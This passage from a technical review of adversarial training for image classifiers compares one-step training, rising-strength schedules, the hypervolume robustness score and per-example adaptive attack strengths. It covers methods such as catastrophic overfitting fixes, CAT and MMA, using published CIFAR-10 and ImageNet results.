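A flat curve under a weak attack shows that the network resists that attack across the range. Here the protection also extended to other one-step attacks. It may also help against attackers who have no access to the network and must prepare their images on a different one. Kurakin and colleagues tested how often images that fooled one ordinary network at 16/255 also fooled another. The rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM and 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. But it was 30% to 46% for repeated FGSM, so an attacker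 without access could also use an iterative attack.

The paper's results therefore support a narrower claim than its recommendation. Training with random strengths was compatible with a similar level of defence against one-step attacks of different strengths, but it didn't make the model robust to the worst perturbation at any strength. The warning about a fixed ε also seems specific to one-step training. In Hou and Liu's grid, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with PGD at a fixed 8/255 still classified 80% of images correctly at 1/255.

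### Catastrophic overfitting

Interest in one-step training revived in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter made FGSM training nearly as effective as PGD training by starting from a random point in the box. They also found that after some epochs, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to about zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2020) traced one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network lost its robustness around epoch 22, regained it around epoch 45 and lost it for good after about epoch 72. During the final collapse, the perturbations that PGD found became smaller on average, although PGD could still search the whole 8/255 box. The network had become vulnerable to perturbations smaller than the ones it trained on.

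Decision boundary distortion occurs when the network classifies the original image correctly, misclassifies it partway along the FGSM perturbation, and classifies it correctly again at full strength. Among the images that the network gets right both without a perturbation and at full strength, the distortion is the share that it misclassifies at some point in between, estimated from 100 points per image. It appeared when PGD accuracy collapsed. With two-step PGD training and with TRADES, it stayed at zero for all 200 epochs.

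*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same pattern. It tested perturbations with 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM length, and after the collapse the small ones did more damage than the large ones. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) suggests that one-step training may lower the loss only near the edge of the box while raising it inside. It also found that images with large loss gradients are more likely to trigger the collapse, so its method uses shorter attack steps for those images.

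Teymourian and colleagues report results that fit what Kurakin and colleagues had described in words. A collapsed CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 8/255 had an accuracy under FGSM of 38% at 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255. Its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at all three strengths.

### Checking several points along the attack direction

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed size of the training perturbations, not to their direction. To prevent it, they keep the one-step direction but search for a suitable size for each image.

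1. Compute a full-size perturbation δ with FGSM from a random start.
2. Divide it into c equal parts and run the network on the image with δ/c, 2δ/c and so on up to δ added. These checks need no gradients.
3. Train on the smallest perturbation that the network gets wrong. If it already misclassifies the starting image, train on the clean image. If it gets every point right, use the full δ.

Early in training, the network misclassifies almost every image, so it trains mostly on clean ones. The average perturbation grows as the network improves. To test whether this gradual increase was enough to prevent collapse, Kim and colleagues trained another network using the same ε for every image in an epoch, set to their method's average perturbation size for that epoch. This network still collapsed, so matching the average was not enough without choosing a size for each image.

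The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results after 200 epochs at 8/255, with accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Three points per image | 87.7 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| Two-step PGD | 86.6 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |

The method prevented the collapse with only 22% more training time, but the network was less robust than those trained with PGD. With a 30-epoch schedule, it was also less robust than one trained using FGSM with a random start, which didn't collapse and reached 45.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD, better than any result in the table. Checking three points per image reached only 37.8%, though its clean accuracy was higher, at 89.1% compared with 84.3%. Kim and colleagues note that the average perturbation didn't grow to the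 full ε under this schedule, so the network trained on weaker attacks.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that checking points along the attack direction also allows training at larger strengths, where FGSM collapses with or without a random start. The paper's own method, which keeps the loss surface flatter, produced more robust models at those strengths.

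The 2016 results are some evidence against the view that a fixed size is the main problem. Kurakin and colleagues varied the size at random, yet their network had only 3.0% accuracy under the iterative attack at 8/255. But their attacked images made up less than a quarter of the loss, and they used a different attack and dataset from Kim and colleagues. Random draws can also miss the sizes at which the network is vulnerable. Kim and colleagues search for those sizes but didn't test random ones, so their experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from searching and how much from varying the size.

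### One-step training in 2026

Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA, their method whose step length depends on curvature, to other one-step methods on CIFAR-10 at four training strengths. N-FGSM, the method from *Make Some Noise*, adds random noise of up to 2ε before a step of size ε. MultiGrad computes gradients from several random starts and changes only the pixel values where all the gradients have the same sign. ATAS takes shorter steps for images with large gradients. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD, apparently at the strength used in training.

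| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |

SORA and N-FGSM avoid the collapse at all four strengths. They are almost equally robust up to 12/255, where SORA has the higher clean accuracy. At 16/255, N-FGSM is two points more robust, but its clean accuracy is over six points lower.

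Training perturbations can exceed the ε in this table. SORA starts from noise of up to ε and can add a step of up to 2ε without clipping the result back to ε, so training at ε = 8/255 can change a pixel value by as much as 24/255. N-FGSM has the same maximum. Both methods therefore train partly on perturbations larger than the test attack allows.

SORA's random step lengths contributed little in an ablation on PathMNIST, although Teymourian and colleagues credit much of the method's success to varied perturbations. Removing the random step lengths lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adjustment to the curvature lowered it to 17.2%. Choosing the step length well mattered more than randomizing it in this test, although SORA's random starting noise still varied the perturbations somewhat.

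One-step training now comes much closer to PGD training than it did in 2016. Teymourian and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks at five strengths from 3/255 to 17/255. As the strength increased, SORA's accuracy under PGD fell from 69.0% to 14.2%, but it was never more than three points below that of a network trained with 10-step PGD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 57.3% clean accuracy and 18.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Plain FGSM training reached 16.0% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack.

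## Raising the strength from epoch to epoch

Training can also increase the attack strength from weak in the first epochs to strong in the last. Guo and colleagues used such a schedule to improve robustness over a range of strengths. They measured that robustness with adversarial hypervolume, the evaluation score whose numerical error was discussed in the comparison of grids.

### The hypervolume score

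The score depends on a model's confidence as well as its answers. For each image, the model's confidence lead is the probability it assigns to the correct label minus the highest probability it assigns to any other label, or zero if the model is wrong. Guo and colleagues call this difference in probability a confidence margin, but the margin in earlier sections is a distance.

An attacker of strength ε reduces the lead as far as possible:

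$$F(\varepsilon)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max\Big(0,\ p_y(x+\delta)-\max_{i\ne y}p_i(x+\delta)\Big)$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gives label i, and y is the correct label. The hypervolume score is the area under this curve up to the largest strength E, with the strength axis rescaled to length 1:

$$H=\frac{1}{E}\int_0^E F(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A model's score is the average of H over the test images. The lead is at most 1, and is zero for a wrong answer, so the score can't exceed the average robust accuracy over the same strengths.

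Suppose E is 8/255 and one model has a lead of 0.3 on an image at every strength. It withstands every attack in the range and scores 0.3. Another model has a lead of 1 up to 4/255 and misclassifies the image at higher strengths. It scores 0.5, although it withstands attacks in only half of the range.

A model's score can even rise without any change in its robustness. A classifier computes a raw output for each class and converts these outputs into probabilities. If a model gives two classes 75% and 25%, doubling its raw outputs changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, which raises the lead from 0.5 to 0.8. The doubling changes no predictions, so the robustness curve stays the same. As the multiplier grows, the score approaches the average robust accuracy.

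### The training algorithm

The training method needs a maximum strength E and a number of epochs T. In epoch t, it works as follows.

1. Set the strength to ε<sub>t</sub> = tE/T.
2. Attack every training image with PGD at strength ε<sub>t</sub>.
3. Train the network on the clean and attacked images with TRADES.

With E = 8/255 and 100 epochs, the strength rises from 0.08/255 in the first epoch to 4/255 in the 50th and reaches 8/255 only in the last. Each image still needs one attack per epoch, so the method takes about as much computation as training at a fixed strength.

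### Why the sweep doesn't minimise the average

The schedule raises the strength in equal steps over the run. Averaging the losses across epochs would approximate the integral over strengths if the network stayed fixed, but training changes it after every batch. The loss at 1/255 comes from an early network and the loss at 7/255 from a late one, so their average isn't the objective of any single set of parameters.

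A toy model shows how much the order can matter. Let the model have one parameter θ and a loss of (θ − ε)²/2 at strength ε, so that the best θ for each strength is the strength itself. With uniform weighting from 0 to 8, the average loss is lowest at θ = 4. Now let the strength rise from 0.08 to 8 over 100 epochs, and let each epoch move θ by a fraction η of the distance to the current strength:

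$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\eta\,(\varepsilon_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

With η = 0.1, θ ends at about 7.3, close to the best value for the strongest attack. Sweeping the strength down from 8 to 0 leaves θ at about 0.7. Drawing the strengths at random keeps θ near 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

The learning rate also matters. If η falls as 1/t, θ is always the plain average of the strengths so far, and the rising sweep ends at 4.04. Deep networks usually train with a learning rate that falls in stages, so early weak attacks may influence the final network more than they do with a constant η. TRADES also includes the clean loss, which has strength zero, in every epoch. Even so, in the last quarter of a sweep up to 8/255, every attack has a strength above 6/255. The schedule is therefore closer to a gradual approach to fixed-strength training at E than to averaging over strengths.

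### What the rising schedule changed

Guo and colleagues tested the schedule by comparing it with training at a fixed strength. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and synthetic images generated by a diffusion model. In a third run, they kept the schedule but removed the synthetic images. The table gives accuracies in percent under a 20-step gradient attack adapted from AutoAttack, with a maximum strength of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2.

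| Training | L∞ clean | L∞ robust | L∞ score | L2 clean | L2 robust | L2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising strength | 90.15 | 54.70 | 0.4622 | 93.50 | 76.28 | 0.7250 |
| Fixed strength | 89.84 | 53.03 | 0.4556 | 93.59 | 74.12 | 0.6978 |
| Rising, no synthetic images | 86.60 | 40.84 | 0.5626 | 90.49 | 63.74 | 0.7292 |

The schedule raised robust accuracy by about two points in both norms and hardly changed clean accuracy. Its effect on the L-infinity score was tiny. Sampling error alone is about 0.004 for an average over 10,000 test images, although part of it cancels when two models are tested on the same images. Guo and colleagues ran their full method with ten random seeds and got an average L-infinity robust accuracy of 55.36%, but they report only one value for the fixed schedule.

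They also trained models with other maximum strengths and compared the L-infinity scores.

| Maximum training strength | Rising | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.5444 | 0.5893 |
| 8/255 | 0.4656 | 0.4622 |
| 12/255 | 0.3431 | 0.3288 |
| 16/255 | 0.2319 | 0.1978 |

The two tables give different scores at 8/255, where 0.4622 is the score for the rising schedule in the first and for the fixed schedule in the second. The standard deviations are the same in both tables, 0.3805 for rising and 0.3809 for fixed, so a copying error seems more likely than a second pair of models. Rising strength does better in both tables, by 0.0066 in one and 0.0034 in the other.

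Guo and colleagues conclude that the schedule significantly improves the score, but at 4/255 it lowers the score by 0.045, which is larger than its gain at any other strength. This may be because the schedule helps mainly by making the start of training easier. Networks often fail to train from random weights at large strengths, but they have little difficulty at 4/255, so a gradual start would help little there.

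### Higher scores with lower accuracy

Without synthetic images, the L-infinity score rose by 0.10 while robust accuracy fell by almost 14 points and clean accuracy by 3.5. Guo and colleagues attribute this mismatch to overconfidence and recommend looking at accuracy as well as the score.

A rough way to separate confidence from accuracy is to assume that robust accuracy falls in a straight line from its clean value to its value at 8/255, and to divide the score by the resulting average accuracy. This gives the average confidence lead on the attacks that a model withstands. For Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, the straight-line average accuracy is within about 1.3 points of the average calculated from all five test strengths. The next table lists the results for two of Guo and colleagues' models and two published models that they tested. The last two columns are new estimates.

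| Model | Clean | Robust | Score | Average accuracy | Lead when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, rising | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.462 | 72% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18, rising, no synthetic images | 86.60% | 40.84% | 0.563 | 64% | 0.88 |
| Published ResNet-18 | 86.86% | 57.71% | 0.364 | 72% | 0.50 |
| Published WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 72.35% | 0.429 | 82% | 0.52 |

The model without synthetic images has the highest score and the lowest average accuracy. The WideResNet has the highest accuracy on clean images and at 8/255, but it scores lower than both of Guo and colleagues' models. Guo and colleagues' full method and the published ResNet-18 have almost the same estimated average accuracy, so confidence could account for nearly all of the difference between the two scores.

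This problem comes from averaging the confidence lead, not from averaging over strengths. Every mistake scores zero, however confident the network is in the wrong answer. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a network can't generally lower its average cross-entropy just by becoming more confident. Average robust accuracy does not depend on confidence.

The scores for ImageNet may also be too high, because the attack was probably weak. An undefended ResNet-50 still classified 26.98% of images correctly at 4/255 under 20 attack steps. Kurakin and colleagues' undefended Inception v3 classified only 5.5% correctly at that strength under five steps of a different attack.

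### Iterative adversarial training

Shaeiri and colleagues had already used iterative adversarial training in 2020, raising the strength during training so that networks could be trained at large strengths. On MNIST, they started at zero and added 0.01 per epoch. To find the largest workable strength, they plotted the training loss under attack and stopped when it suddenly jumped.

The next table compares this method with their other way of reaching 0.4, a single jump from a network trained at 0.3. The attack is PGD with 200 steps.

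| MNIST training | Clean | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Rising from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

Raising the strength gradually gave about one point higher accuracy under attack than raising it in a single jump. On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues tried several linear and exponential schedules, but the resulting networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. They give no numbers for these runs, so it isn't clear how close any schedule came to working.

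A single jump in strength worked on CIFAR-10, at least up to 16/255. A ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 was then trained for five more epochs at either 16/255 or 32/255.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The jump to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and raised accuracy at 16/255 by 14. After the jump to 32/255, the network was less accurate at 16/255 and below than the one trained at 16/255. Starting from weights from ordinary training didn't help, so the network needed some robustness before training on the strong attacks.

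To find out why a robust starting point helps, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the adversarial loss along a straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. When training started from random weights, the loss curve was convex at small strengths, so gradient descent along the line would have met no barrier. At large strengths the curve was not convex, but it became nearly so when training started from weights already robust at 0.3. A straight line is only one path through a high-dimensional space, but the result fits the idea that training at a smaller strength leads the network to a region from which it can reach a more robust solution.

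### Weaker attacks at the same strength

Early attacks can also be easier without a smaller ε. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, kept ε fixed and controlled how thoroughly PGD searched the box. They measured the room left for improvement with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition:

$$c(\delta)=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,g\rangle$$

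Here g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, ‖g‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and ⟨δ, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of δ and g. If the loss were linear, c would equal the most the loss could still rise inside the box.

For example, an image might have two pixel values, with ε = 8, a gradient of (0.02, −0.01) and a perturbation of (8, −4). The first value has already changed by the maximum of 8. Lowering the second by another 4 would raise the loss by 0.04. The formula gives the same result, 8 × 0.03 − 0.20 = 0.04. A value of zero means that following the gradient can't raise the loss any further, although the loss may be higher elsewhere in the box.

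Wang and colleagues found that replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs improved final robustness. They then developed a gradual version that stops the attack on each image once c falls below a threshold. For CIFAR-10, the threshold starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero by epoch 100. Each attack starts from random noise that nearly fills the box, so even the early perturbations have almost the full L-infinity size.

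They compared the method with ordinary PGD training at 8/255 and with an earlier method that gradually increases the number of PGD steps. Each entry gives the percent accuracy on clean images, under 20-step PGD and under C&W, an attack with a different loss that compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Training | Eight-layer network | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 66.3 / 40.0 / 36.3 | 87.3 / 45.8 / 46.8 |
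| Increasing number of steps | 72.4 / 40.1 / 35.8 | 77.4 / 46.1 / 42.3 |
| Falling threshold | 72.2 / 42.4 / 37.3 | 85.0 / 48.7 / 47.3 |

The falling threshold improved accuracy under PGD by two to three points on both networks, but improved accuracy under C&W by less than one point. The gains were also smaller when Wang and colleagues trained and tested at 2/255, much as the rising schedule lost its advantage at small strengths. Their results show that training can benefit from easier attacks at the start even when ε is fixed. So when a rising ε gives better results, the improvement may come from the easier start rather than from covering weak strengths.

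### Reaching full strength before the end

Other schedules reach the target strength early and hold it. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) compares several on CIFAR-10 with labels for only 8% of the training images. Another network supplies provisional labels for the rest. Some of the schedules rise linearly to 8/255 and stay there, while others overshoot to 10/255 or 12/255 and drop back to 8/255.

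The table gives averages over three runs of 100 epochs, tested at 8/255. All of these runs also adjusted the perturbation for each image.

| Schedule | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 8/255 | 82.78 | 56.02 | 50.90 |
| Rising for 50 epochs | 83.71 | 56.36 | 50.70 |
| Rising for 60 epochs | 83.85 | 56.34 | 50.52 |
| Rising for 70 epochs | 84.52 | 56.38 | 50.51 |
| Up to 10/255 at epoch 70, then 8/255 | 83.31 | 56.72 | 51.21 |
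| Up to 12/255 at epoch 70, then 8/255 | 82.42 | 56.76 | 51.41 |

A longer rise gave higher clean accuracy and slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack, but the AutoAttack differences are about as large as the spread between runs. The learning rate may explain the trend. Ye and colleagues cut it at epochs 60 and 70, so nearly all the large training steps in the longest rise were at strengths below 8/255. The overshoot put some of the large steps above 8/255, which may have had the same effect as training above the attack strength. Without the adjustment for each image, a 60-epoch rise increased clean accuracy by 0.6 points and left accuracy under AutoAttack unchanged.

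*FrameShield* (2025) tested a linear rise in strength from 0.1/255 to 2/255 for detecting unusual events in video. The rise gave no significant benefit over a fixed strength, even though training at a fixed 1/255 or 2/255 was unstable on this task.

The largest gains come from fine-tuning, which adapts a network already trained on other data to a new task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six networks that had been pretrained without adversarial training. Training at a fixed strength of 4/255 delayed learning of the new task, and validation accuracy on photographs of different aircraft models stayed below 5% for more than 30 epochs. Their schedule starts with only clean images, then raises the strength linearly and holds it at the target for the final epochs.

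The next table shows the results of Ngnawé and colleagues for Swin, an image transformer, on aircraft models, everyday objects (Caltech) and dog breeds. Each entry gives, in percent, clean accuracy, robust accuracy at the target strength, and the average accuracy over all strengths up to the target, which they call expected robustness.

| Dataset and target | Fixed strength | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
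| Aircraft, 4/255 | 7.7 / 4.8 / 6.1 | 73.8 / 32.0 / 53.8 |
| Caltech, 4/255 | 80.0 / 57.2 / 69.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 / 72.0 |
| Dogs, 4/255 | 61.9 / 26.9 / 44.2 | 72.7 / 24.3 / 48.5 |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 4.2 / 2.7 / 3.5 | 69.2 / 22.4 / 45.1 |
| Caltech, 8/255 | 68.9 / 38.1 / 53.4 | 80.3 / 38.7 / 60.3 |
| Dogs, 8/255 | 46.1 / 11.1 / 26.7 | 60.5 / 8.7 / 31.1 |

The schedule turned a nearly useless model into a working one on the aircraft images. It raised the average over strengths on the dog breeds but lowered accuracy at the target. At 4/255, the schedule raised the average in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, but it lowered accuracy at the target strength in nine of them. In those nine cases, a developer who cares only about attacks at the target strength would do better with fixed-strength training.

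## Choosing a strength for each example instead of drawing it at random

Schedules and random draws set the perturbation strength without regard to the image. A strong enough perturbation changes what an image shows, and a weaker one is enough if the image already resembles another class. Several training methods therefore search for a suitable strength for each image.

### When a perturbation changes the correct label

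Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, give the example of a bird picture from the CIFAR-10 training set. Some images within 8/255 of this picture look like deer, yet adversarial training teaches the network to label them all "bird". A network that learned to do this would misclassify similar deer at test time.

Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label of image x. Unlike the margin m(x), r(x) depends only on what people see in the picture, not on the network. At strengths above r(x), even a perfect classifier has a high worst-case loss, because the loss is still computed with the original label.

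This limits how far an average over strengths should extend. With uniform weighting from 0 to E, the share of an image's weight that lies above r(x) is (E − r(x))/E. If r(x) is 5/255, that share is 37.5% for E = 8/255 and 69% for E = 16/255. Cross-entropy is also highest at these strengths, so they affect training more than their share suggests. Lowering E to suit the most ambiguous image would remove the problem, but clearer images would then face much weaker attacks than they could take. A better objective would give each image its own range:

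$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{E_x}\int_0^{E_x}M_\theta(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon\Big],\qquad E_x=\min\big(E,\,r(x)\big)$$

Nobody knows r(x), and measuring it would mean showing people altered versions of every training image, so the methods below use the network's margin instead. But when an attack on a picture of a bird succeeds at 5/255, either the picture now shows something else or it still shows a bird and the network has misclassified it. A weaker attack is justified only if the picture has changed to show something else, since a network that misclassifies a bird needs more training on that image.

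It isn't clear how often labels change at 8/255. Balaji and colleagues' evidence is visual, and they perturb the images by 16/255. They show training images to which their method gave small strengths, many of them ambiguous, that look like another class after this perturbation. The images they show with large strengths still look like their own class.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the harm of too large a strength with two classes of points on either side of a line, each with a margin of 1.75. Adversarial training at strength 1 found nearly the right line. At strength 4, no line could classify every point correctly under attack, so training gave up accuracy on some points and produced a badly distorted boundary.

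An experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that, with real images, a large common strength can hurt accuracy on new examples even when the network satisfies nearly every constraint in training. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at strengths of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and attacked each version at 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Accuracy on training images was above 99% for all three, but accuracy on test images fell from 69.8% for the version trained at 0.01 to 66.0% for the one trained at 0.03. They also report almost no training errors at any strength below the training strength. If so, the boxes around training images of different classes hardly overlap at these strengths, because a network can't assign two classes to the same image.

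### Searching afresh each time

The Wasserstein attack described earlier (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) starts a new search for every image and multiplies the strength by a constant factor until the attack succeeds. The Wasserstein distance measures how much of an image's brightness an attacker moves and how far.

Multiplying the strength by a fixed factor covers a wide range in few stages. Doubling from 0.5 reaches 8 at the fifth strength tried, while equal steps of 0.5 need 16. However, multiplying is less precise. If the attack is perfect and the margin is above the starting strength, the final strength can be almost the factor times the margin. Under doubling, an image with a margin of 4.1 gets an attack of strength 8.

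Starting over for every image lets the strength adapt immediately as the network changes, but it repeats work, since most margins probably change little from one epoch to the next. A program can avoid this by storing one number for each training image and adjusting it each time the image is used.

### Instance-adaptive training

Balaji and colleagues store a strength for each image and update it once per epoch, using a step size γ and a smoothing factor β.

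1. Attack the image with PGD at the stored strength plus γ. If the network still answers correctly, take this larger strength as the candidate.
2. If the attack succeeded, try again at the stored strength, and take that as the candidate if the network now answers correctly.
3. If both attacks succeeded, take the stored strength minus γ.
4. Move the stored strength a fraction β of the way to the candidate. Train on an attack at this new strength, or on the clean image if the network misclassifies it even without an attack.

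The smoothing makes the strengths change slowly. For example, with γ = 2/255 and β = 0.1, a strength moves by at most 0.2/255 per epoch, so it takes at least 20 epochs to fall from 8/255 to 4/255.

With 10 PGD steps, this procedure takes 21 or 31 forward-backward passes per image, compared with 11 for fixed-strength training. Balaji and colleagues also describe in words a version that needs no extra attack. It raises or lowers the strength according to whether the training attack succeeded.

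An untrained network gets most images wrong, so every example's strength would shrink quickly at the start. To prevent this, Balaji and colleagues usually train with the same strength for every example during the first 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table compares their models with and without this warm-up. The PGD attack uses 1,000 steps at a strength of 8/255. The transfer attack uses perturbations made for a separately trained copy of the model, and the last column gives accuracy on corrupted images.

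| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | PGD | Transfer | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fixed at 8/255 | 83.20 | 42.36 | 59.80 | 73.73 |
| ResNet-18, adaptive | 87.26 | 41.16 | 59.87 | 78.82 |
| ResNet-18, adaptive, no warm-up | 89.62 | 38.08 | 58.89 | 81.10 |
| WideResNet, fixed at 8/255 | 86.85 | 44.84 | 62.77 | 77.99 |
| WideResNet, adaptive | 91.34 | 46.54 | 58.20 | 83.13 |
| WideResNet, adaptive, no warm-up | 92.62 | 41.11 | 53.08 | 84.92 |

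Adaptive strengths raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by four points and lowered its accuracy under PGD by one point. The WideResNet improved on both measures, but its accuracy under the transfer attack fell by 4.6 points. Another table in the same paper lists the WideResNet's clean accuracy as 90.67%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by about nine points for both networks, while accuracy under PGD fell by 2.8 points for ResNet-18 and 1.1 points for the WideResNet.

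Lowering a fixed training strength also trades robustness for clean accuracy, so the adaptive method has to offer a better tradeoff. Balaji and colleagues trained fixed-strength models at every multiple of 1/255 up to 8/255, and the adaptive models did better than the resulting tradeoff curve. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 results suggest the same. Interpolating between their models trained at 4/255 and 8/255 gives about 38% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 for a clean accuracy of 87.3%, three percentage points below the adaptive model. This is only a rough check because the two groups used different training set-ups.

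The ImageNet results cover several attack strengths. The attacker tries to make the model assign each image to a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing just any mistake, so the accuracies are higher than under an ordinary attack. The last column is a new estimate of average robust accuracy over strengths from 0 to 16/255, calculated with the trapezoidal rule.

| ImageNet training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Average |
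|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fixed at 16/255 | 50.99 | 50.89 | 49.11 | 44.71 | 35.82 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50, adaptive | 62.71 | 61.52 | 54.63 | 39.90 | 22.72 | 49.7 |
| ResNet-152, fixed at 16/255 | 57.26 | 56.77 | 54.75 | 49.86 | 40.40 | 52.6 |
| ResNet-152, adaptive | 67.44 | 65.97 | 59.28 | 45.01 | 27.85 | 54.5 |

Adaptive training does clearly better than fixed-strength training up to 8/255 but clearly worse from 12/255, so their averages differ by only two or three points. The fixed-strength models were trained at the top of the range, which makes them a weak baseline for comparing averages. A model trained at a fixed 8/255 might have closed the gap.

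### Customised adversarial training

Customised adversarial training (CAT) stores a perturbation strength for each image, starting at zero. Each time it trains on an image, it attacks the image at the stored strength plus a constant η. If the attack fails, CAT stores the larger strength, up to a maximum; otherwise it keeps the old one. In both cases the network trains on the perturbation from that attack, so the search takes no extra attacks.

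With η = 1/255, an image's strength takes at least eight epochs to reach 8/255, so CAT also starts training with weak attacks. But CAT never lowers a stored strength, even if the network later loses robustness on that image, whereas Balaji and colleagues' rule would lower it.

CAT also softens the labels. Cheng and colleagues argue that an image on the border between two classes should get a prediction of 50% for each, so training it towards 100% for the original class is wrong. They replace the label y, written as a list of probabilities with a 1 for the correct class, with

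$$\tilde y=(1-c\,\varepsilon_x)\,y+c\,\varepsilon_x\,u$$

Here ε<sub>x</sub> is the image's stored strength, c is a constant and u is a random list of probabilities that add up to 1. With c = 10 and a strength of 8/255, about 31% of the label is random.

Softening the label weakens the pressure to enlarge the margin. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is the predicted probability minus the label's probability for that class. With two classes, the predicted probability at the border is 0.5. If a fraction s of the label is random, the correct class's label averages 1 − s/2, so the derivative averages −(1 − s)/2. With s = 0.31, the average push away from the border is 69% as strong as with the original label. With s = 1, the average label equals the 50% prediction that Cheng and colleagues call ideal, and the average push is zero.

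Cheng and colleagues reported that a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached 93.48% accuracy on clean images, 73% under PGD and 71% under C&W. The best earlier results they cite are 58.6% under PGD and 56.8% under C&W. In their view, adaptive strengths don't work well without softened labels.

These accuracies need checking with stronger attacks. Cheng and colleagues observed that models trained with softened labels tend to do better against PGD than against C&W, which suggests PGD misses some perturbations that a different loss can find. They also offered a version of CAT that adds a loss like C&W's to training, to improve results under that attack. Good results under both attacks therefore don't rule out weaknesses to others. AutoAttack, released the same year, would be a better test of a 14-point improvement.

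### Training at the margin

MMA (max-margin adversarial) training, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2018, attacks each example at its own margin. The stored strengths in the other two methods also move towards each example's margin, because they rise when attacks fail and stop rising or fall when attacks succeed.

A short derivation shows why training there enlarges the margin. For a perturbed image, take the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output for the correct class. Let G<sub>θ</sub>(ε) be the largest value of this difference that an attacker can reach at strength ε. The network fails once G<sub>θ</sub> passes zero, so the margin m satisfies G<sub>θ</sub>(m) = 0. If G<sub>θ</sub> is smooth and rising at that point, differentiating with respect to the parameters gives

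$$\nabla_\theta m=-\frac{\nabla_\theta G_\theta(m)}{G'_\theta(m)}$$

where G′ is the slope with respect to strength. A parameter step that lowers G at strength m therefore raises m. For the linear classifier from earlier, with z = 2 and a dual norm of 0.25, the margin is 2/0.25 = 8 and the slope is 0.25. Raising z by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.4.

The loss is a poor measure of robustness when every image is attacked at its own margin. At the decision boundary, the correct class is tied with another class, so on CIFAR-10 its probability is between 10% and 50% and the cross-entropy is between 0.69 and 2.30. An image with a margin of 1/255 can therefore have the same loss as one with a margin of 8/255. Progress is visible instead in the attack strengths, which increase as the model becomes more robust.

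The search is linked to averaging over strengths because enlarging margins below E directly raises average robust accuracy under uniform weighting, which depends only on the margins capped at E. Random sampling targets the same average less directly, through cross-entropy at strengths across the range. For an image with a margin of 3/255, five eighths of uniform draws up to 8/255 lie above the margin, where the loss is high and the picture may have changed. A search keeps the attack near 3/255 until the margin grows.

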